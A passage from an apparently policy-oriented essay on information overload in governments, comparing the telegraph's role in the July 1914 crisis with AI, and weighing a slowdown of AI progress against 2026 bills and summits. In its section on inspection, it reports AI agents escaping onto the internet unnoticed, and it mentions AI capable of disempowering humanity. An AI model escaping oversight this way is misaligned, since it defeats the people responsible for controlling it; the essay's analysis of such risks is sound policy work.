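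AI could even reverse the direction of an effect seen in past overload. Hurried patent examiners granted doubtful patents because refusing took work. If software can draft a plausible objection in seconds, refusing becomes the easy choice, and hurried examiners might reject good inventions instead. The finding that people short of time choose whatever takes the least effort seems more likely to hold, but it can't be used to predict their decisions without knowing which choice AI has made easiest.

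### The telegraph in July 1914

The telegraph is a useful test because it sped up both crises and the governments that handled them. Messages between capitals could take weeks or months before the telegraph, and took less than a day afterwards. Steury (2004), in *Under the Wire*, reviews the historian David Paull Nickles's book of the same name on how this changed diplomacy. Embassy staff had to encode every outgoing message and decipher a growing number of incoming ones. Ambassadors lost much of their independence as foreign ministries took over the decisions. Newspaper readers formed opinions while a crisis was still going on, and governments lost the weeks in which tempers used to cool.

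The telegraph sped up messages but not the people at either end. One morning in 1859, a telegram reached the railway station in Augsburg, asking a senior Bavarian official to meet the king's train 55 minutes later. According to Johnston's *The Telegraphic Revolution*, it took eight minutes for a messenger to get the telegram and another twenty for him to travel the 1.6 kilometres to the official's house. He then had to wait ten more minutes, by which time 38 of the 55 minutes had passed.

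The most famous case is the crisis that began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of harsh demands. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and within a week most of Europe's great powers were at war.

The historian Stephen Kern partly blames the telegraph for the failure of diplomacy in July 1914. Kern (1983), in *The Culture of Time and Space*, also says the telephone complicated diplomacy. Digital Watch's *From the Telegraph to Twitter* quotes him on the "crossed messages, delays, sudden surprises, and unpredictable timing" that telegraphy contributed. For example, telegrams between the German emperor and the Russian tsar crossed on 29 and 30 July. CircleID (2014) goes further and calls diplomats' inability to cope with the volume and speed of messages the major problem.

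There is some first-hand evidence that messages overloaded officials in the July 1914 crisis. On 27 July the French ambassador in St Petersburg wrote in his diary that telegrams and calls were overwhelming him and that his head was spinning. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) quotes the diary, along with Nickles's view that the flood of messages made it harder for governments to decide. But it also reports that recent historians regard the telegrams between the German and Russian emperors as one episode among many rather than decisive.

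Steury admires Nickles's book but thinks speed "certainly was not the issue" in 1914, because Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), ministers agreed on the ultimatum on 7 July and had the text essentially ready by 12 July, but held it back because the French president was about to visit St Petersburg.

The historian Annika Mombauer writes in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that Vienna deliberately delayed its demands to Serbia until the French president was at sea on his way home, so that France and Russia could not easily agree on a response. She adds that Vienna wrote the demands so that Serbia would refuse them. Russia's ministers decided to ask for more time. Herwig's *Military Doomsday Machine* similarly argues that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately.

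After the assassination of Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Vienna took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum and gave it two days to reply. Austrian leaders had time to make their decisive choices, so the telegraph cannot explain them. European governments had also used the telegraph throughout the previous decade, when they settled several crises by negotiation. It more plausibly mattered after 23 July, when the other powers were trying to keep the war from spreading. *The Thirteen Days*, an account of that period, describes events moving at different speeds in each capital despite the telegraph, until nobody could tell which message answered which.

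Faster messages could also have helped. A telegram from the German emperor led the tsar to call off general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, although he gave in to his generals the next day. An American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warning of war to Washington by letter on 13 July. It arrived on the 27th, a day before Austria declared war.

Getting political consent remained slow throughout. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could not promise to support France because the cabinet was divided until Germany invaded Belgium, and better communications would not have united it sooner.

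Human reactions to stress also persisted. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) analysed the leaders' own messages to test whether stress changed how they saw time and the choices open to them. He found that they tended to think their own side had few choices and their enemies had many. This fits the idea that threat narrows thinking, but, as with the complexity scores, a decision to fight could explain the words equally well.

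The case supports the sorting fairly well. The telegraph removed a delay in moving information, added to the work of handling it, and did little about attention or consent. It probably made shorter deadlines practical. With only couriers, Serbia could not have consulted Russia within 48 hours, and an ultimatum that short would have looked absurd. If AI lets governments answer faster, rivals may give them less time to answer, which is the kind of adaptation Lucas warned about.

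The comparison has an important limit because AI can read messages, while the telegraph could only carry them. An AI system could have sorted the French ambassador's telegrams, spotted the ones that had crossed and drafted replies, but it could not have made leaders in Vienna want a peaceful outcome.

### Discard the old evidence or keep it?

The best argument for discarding the old studies is that they measured work people will soon stop doing. The size of the effect they found depended on an examiner's search taking hours, and AI can do much of that search in minutes. By the time researchers know enough about AI-assisted offices to adjust the old figures, they can measure those offices directly. AI is also improving so quickly that the effect may change again before anyone finishes the adjustment.

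This argument weakens past estimates of the size of overload's effects. We shouldn't expect halving an AI-assisted patent examiner's time to raise grants by the amount that Frakes and Wasserman measured. The argument does less to weaken past findings about how overload happens, since a minister with AI still has the same number of hours in the day and still needs a legislature's vote. Many offices also use AI for only a small part of their work, so the old evidence still applies fairly well to them.

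The best argument for still using the past evidence is that people still make the final decisions, and people short of time have cut corners in several different jobs. AI gives them a new way to do so, because they can accept a draft without checking it. On this view, the old studies may even underestimate the danger, since an overworked examiner in 2005 still had to read an application before granting it.

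Applying past overload evidence to AI assumes that people will remain the last check. In low-risk work, an office might let software decide most cases and send only the doubtful ones to staff. If the software were accurate, a surge of cases would hardly affect quality, and the old evidence would apply only to the doubtful cases. Governments have good reason to keep a person in charge of irreversible decisions, so the evidence about human limits should stay relevant longest where mistakes do the most harm.

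### An experiment with two workloads

Trials of AI in government offices usually compare people with and without AI at an ordinary workload. They show whether AI helps at that load, but not whether it protects people from overload. To test that, researchers would also have to vary the workload, by randomly assigning officials to a normal or double load, with or without AI. The table gives invented error rates for three possible results.

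| | Errors at normal load | Errors at double load | Harm from overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| With AI, if the old finding transfers | 6% | 16% | 10 points |
| With AI, if it protects people | 6% | 8% | 2 points |
| With AI, if people stop checking | 6% | 26% | 20 points |

At a normal load, all three AI groups look equally good. In the last row, AI helps every day until the emergency, when it makes things worse than having no AI. Telling the three groups apart would take a large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. A study of 26 teams, like Kamphuis's first experiment on threat, would be much too small.

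The extra load should include unrelated problems that arrive together, as they would for officials under correlated arrival. Some tasks should also need another team's agreement, so that the experiment can measure how much of the delay comes from waiting for consent. AI teams might finish their analysis in a tenth of the time and still wait just as long for the other side. In some runs, the people sending in the work should also have AI.

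An easier test is possible at the Patent Office, which already gives examiners AI search tools. Researchers could repeat Frakes and Wasserman's study of promotions for the years before and after the tools arrived. If the jump in grants at each promotion shrank, slow searching was probably a main cause of the original jump. If it stayed the same, the cause was more likely something that better search doesn't fix, such as the effort of writing and defending a refusal. Researchers would also have to check whether the office cut examiners' hours over the same period.

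## Does slowing AI progress do more than tackling each challenge?

Nobody yet knows whether AI protects officials from overload or leaves them more exposed to it. Governments that don't want to wait for the answer could try slowing AI progress so that fewer hard decisions arrive each year.

Slowing AI progress could delay many challenges at once only because they share a driver. No single policy could have held back the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the floods in Pakistan and the locusts in Kenya, which had little in common except their timing. If AI capability is a common cause, anything that makes the next level of capability take two years instead of one delays every challenge that depends on it. A stockpile of masks, by contrast, helps against a virus but not against hacking.

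Slowing AI progress also delays challenges that nobody has thought of. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated" among the new sources of destruction. No government can prepare a vaccine against an unknown weapon or negotiate a treaty about it, but slower progress would delay the weapon if it depends on more capable AI. This is the clearest advantage of slowing progress over measures aimed at particular challenges.

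Slowing AI progress doesn't remove abilities that models already have. By late 2026 models could break into a well-defended network, and defenders would have to cope with that even if all AI progress stopped.

A pause delays every challenge by the same amount, while a slower pace also spreads them out. Suppose three challenges would arrive three, four and five years from now. A one-year pause moves them to years four, five and six, still a year apart. Halving the pace moves them to years six, eight and ten, two years apart. The pause does give governments an extra year to prepare, though they may not use it.

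### Emissions and wildfires

The nearest precedent is climate heating, which Lawrence and colleagues think weakens six of their nine global systems: the climate itself, ecosystems, health, food, infrastructure and the economy. Cutting emissions eases the pressure on all six, whereas a flood wall protects one town from one hazard.

Lawrence and colleagues warn against "trigger fixation", or blaming a crisis on the event that set it off. During Canada's worst wildfire season on record, in 2023, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires, which have always started fires. The fires were so destructive because a hotter climate, changes in land use and poor forest management had left more for them to burn. Lawrence and colleagues add that trigger fixation helps leaders avoid responsibility for the deeper causes, and that while a stress keeps growing, a trigger will almost inevitably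 come along. Similarly, a government that treats the hack of a hospital as the work of one gang will probably face another gang with a better AI model.

The comparison with carbon emissions is weaker in other respects. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of generating electricity, and a solar farm can supply the same electricity without it, whereas slowing AI progress holds back the product itself, which defenders also need. A tonne of carbon avoided does as much good in Norway as in China, but a dangerous AI ability can spread everywhere once one developer publishes it. If half the leading companies slowed down, the delay might therefore be far less than half of what a general slowdown would achieve.

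Climate policy also shows how hard it is to slow a cause that several problems share. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half, and towns have needed flood walls in the meantime.

### How much would slowing help?

The answer depends largely on how much AI adds to the capacity of the people who respond. The illustration below uses invented numbers. Let *g* be the pace of AI progress, as a multiple of today's. Each unit of pace brings *c* hard decisions a year. People can settle *h* decisions a year without AI, and each unit of pace lets them settle *a* more, because faster progress also brings better tools. Then:

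load = *c* × *g* / (*h* + *a* × *g*)

A load above 1 means overload. The table assumes that *c* is 2 and *h* is 3.

| Capacity AI adds (*a*) | Load at pace 10 | Load at pace 5 | Pace at which overload begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.77 | Never |

If AI adds no capacity, halving the pace halves the load. If *a* is 1, halving the pace cuts the load by only about a fifth, because it also halves the capacity AI adds. Overload then continues until the pace falls to 3. If *a* is 2, the load never reaches 1, so overload never occurs. Halving the pace ends the overload only in the third row.

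The load is a ratio, and it understates what slowing achieves. If *a* is again 1 and AI progresses by 20 units, 40 hard decisions arrive at any pace. At pace 10, this progress takes two years, in which people can settle 26 decisions, leaving 14. At pace 5, it takes four years, in which they can settle 32, leaving 8. The gain comes entirely from the extra two years of unaided human work.

The same numbers can be used to compare slowing AI progress with tackling challenges one by one. Suppose the decisions come from ten equally demanding challenges, and governments settle two of them before they arrive. That cuts *c* from 2 to 1.6. With *a* at 1 and the pace still at 10, the load falls to 1.23, slightly lower than if governments had halved the pace and settled nothing early. If AI added no capacity, they would have to settle five of the ten early to match halving the pace. With *a* at 1, settling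 two early and also halving the pace brings the load to exactly 1.

The comparison overstates the benefit of settling challenges early, because the formula leaves out the work of settling two challenges in advance, and because governments can't settle a challenge that nobody has foreseen. The formula also assumes that officials get better tools as soon as companies make them. Agencies that use 18-month-old models fall further behind the best models when progress speeds up, so *a* probably shrinks as *g* grows. In that case, slowing AI progress would help more than the table suggests.

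No one has measured *a*, and it surely varies by field. It may be close to *c* in computer security, where AI can find flaws and write fixes. It is probably much lower where a remedy needs a vaccine factory or a vote in a legislature. If so, slowing AI progress would help most against engineered viruses and disputes over power, and least against hacking, the challenge that has already arrived.

### What the 2026 proposals would slow

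The broadest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, each advanced system would need federal approval before release, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would only postpone the challenges, but the approval requirement could slow AI progress permanently.

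The bill may go much further than its sponsors' summary suggests. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes new cabinet departments, but its reading of the text is a natural one. A ban that broad would also take away tools that defenders and officials use now, so *a* would fall along with *g*.

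*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. He hopes it might win some Republican votes. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If that is right, removing AI's contribution to research would slow this improvement by at least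 a quarter, and by more later if the feedback loop grew stronger.

The ban's scope is hard to define. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Companies already use AI for a large share of their research, so a law would have to set a limit on that use. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, has proposed leaving that decision to a regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the work. The agency would license the training of models, and independent auditors inside every leading company would report to it.

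The "Manchester Compact" that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November wouldn't directly slow AI development, although his main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

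The first guardrail could still slow AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is no reliable proof that today's safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments demanded such proof before developers went further, development would have to stop until someone found it. Burnham's announcement doesn't include that requirement.

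Most of the announcement's firm commitments concern cyberattacks. One had just hit the work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. The government promised a review of every department's defences and a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences. By contrast, Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

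Talks between the United States and China have also not slowed AI progress. A meeting in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a safety channel. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The US Treasury secretary said they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Just before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This is the only one of these measures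 that would slow AI progress, and it would slow only China's.

American voters may have done more to slow AI than any of these governments. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November elections. But these measures were about what people wanted near their homes, and companies can build elsewhere. They would also do little to stop a loop of software improvement running in existing data centres.

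### Objections and replies

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to bring longer healthy lives and great material abundance, and they do not argue that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten (an invented figure), each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

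One reply is that a delayed benefit still arrives, while a permanent dictatorship or human extinction can't be undone. If a year's delay led to six million deaths, about 0.07% of the world's population, it would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, counting only people alive now. For a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than six percentage points. People who take extinction from AI seriously will therefore accept a long delay, while those who expect only ordinary disasters will probably refuse even a short one. Exempting medical uses would ease the conflict, but that may be difficult because the most capable models tend to be general-purpose.

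A country that slows alone may lose its lead to rivals. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's efforts need the support of the United States and China. The best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If the leading developers paused and others didn't, open models could catch up within about that time. The leaders could still pause briefly without losing their lead, and they could offer to extend the pause if others joined. It is also unclear whether China would refuse. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House summit in September while Trump resisted curbs. But calling for safeguards commits a country to little, and neither China nor the United States has agreed to let the other inspect its companies.

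Inspection would be hard even with consent. Governments can count chips and find large data centres, but better software leaves little outward trace. Companies sometimes miss what happens inside their own systems. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident became known in July. Auditors inside the companies, as Khanna proposes, and employees who report violations would have a better chance of catching them than outside inspectors. Several employees of AI companies have already endorsed the Sanders bill. Imperfect enforcement would still slow progress somewhat if the violators weren't among the leaders.

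The Cascade Institute's own reasoning suggests that AI progress may be the wrong place to intervene, because competition drives it. Sanders's office quotes earlier promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if the technology outran their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That is a little harsh on Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview from the public, though it kept developing stronger models meanwhile. But a law can work without removing the competition, much as a carbon tax can cut emissions without reducing people's desire for warm homes. If every company has to slow down, none loses customers to a rival by doing so. This may be one reason the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more oversight. This approach doesn't work between countries, because they have no common legislature.

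Relying on a slowdown could also create a shared weakness, like spare pumps that all depend on one power supply. If a government counted on the slowdown and neglected vaccines and software repairs, it would be unprepared for every challenge at once when the slowdown ended.

The end of a long pause could itself bring a rush of challenges, because researchers would keep having ideas and factories would keep making chips during the pause. gw traces OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 to a backlog of this kind. If a worldwide pause ended overnight, the same thing could happen at every leading company, and the challenges would arrive closer together than if nobody had paused. Governments could reduce this danger by raising a limit on computing power in small steps over several years. They could also limit the stock of chips, but that would be a much larger intervention than any described in the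 summaries of the bills before Congress.
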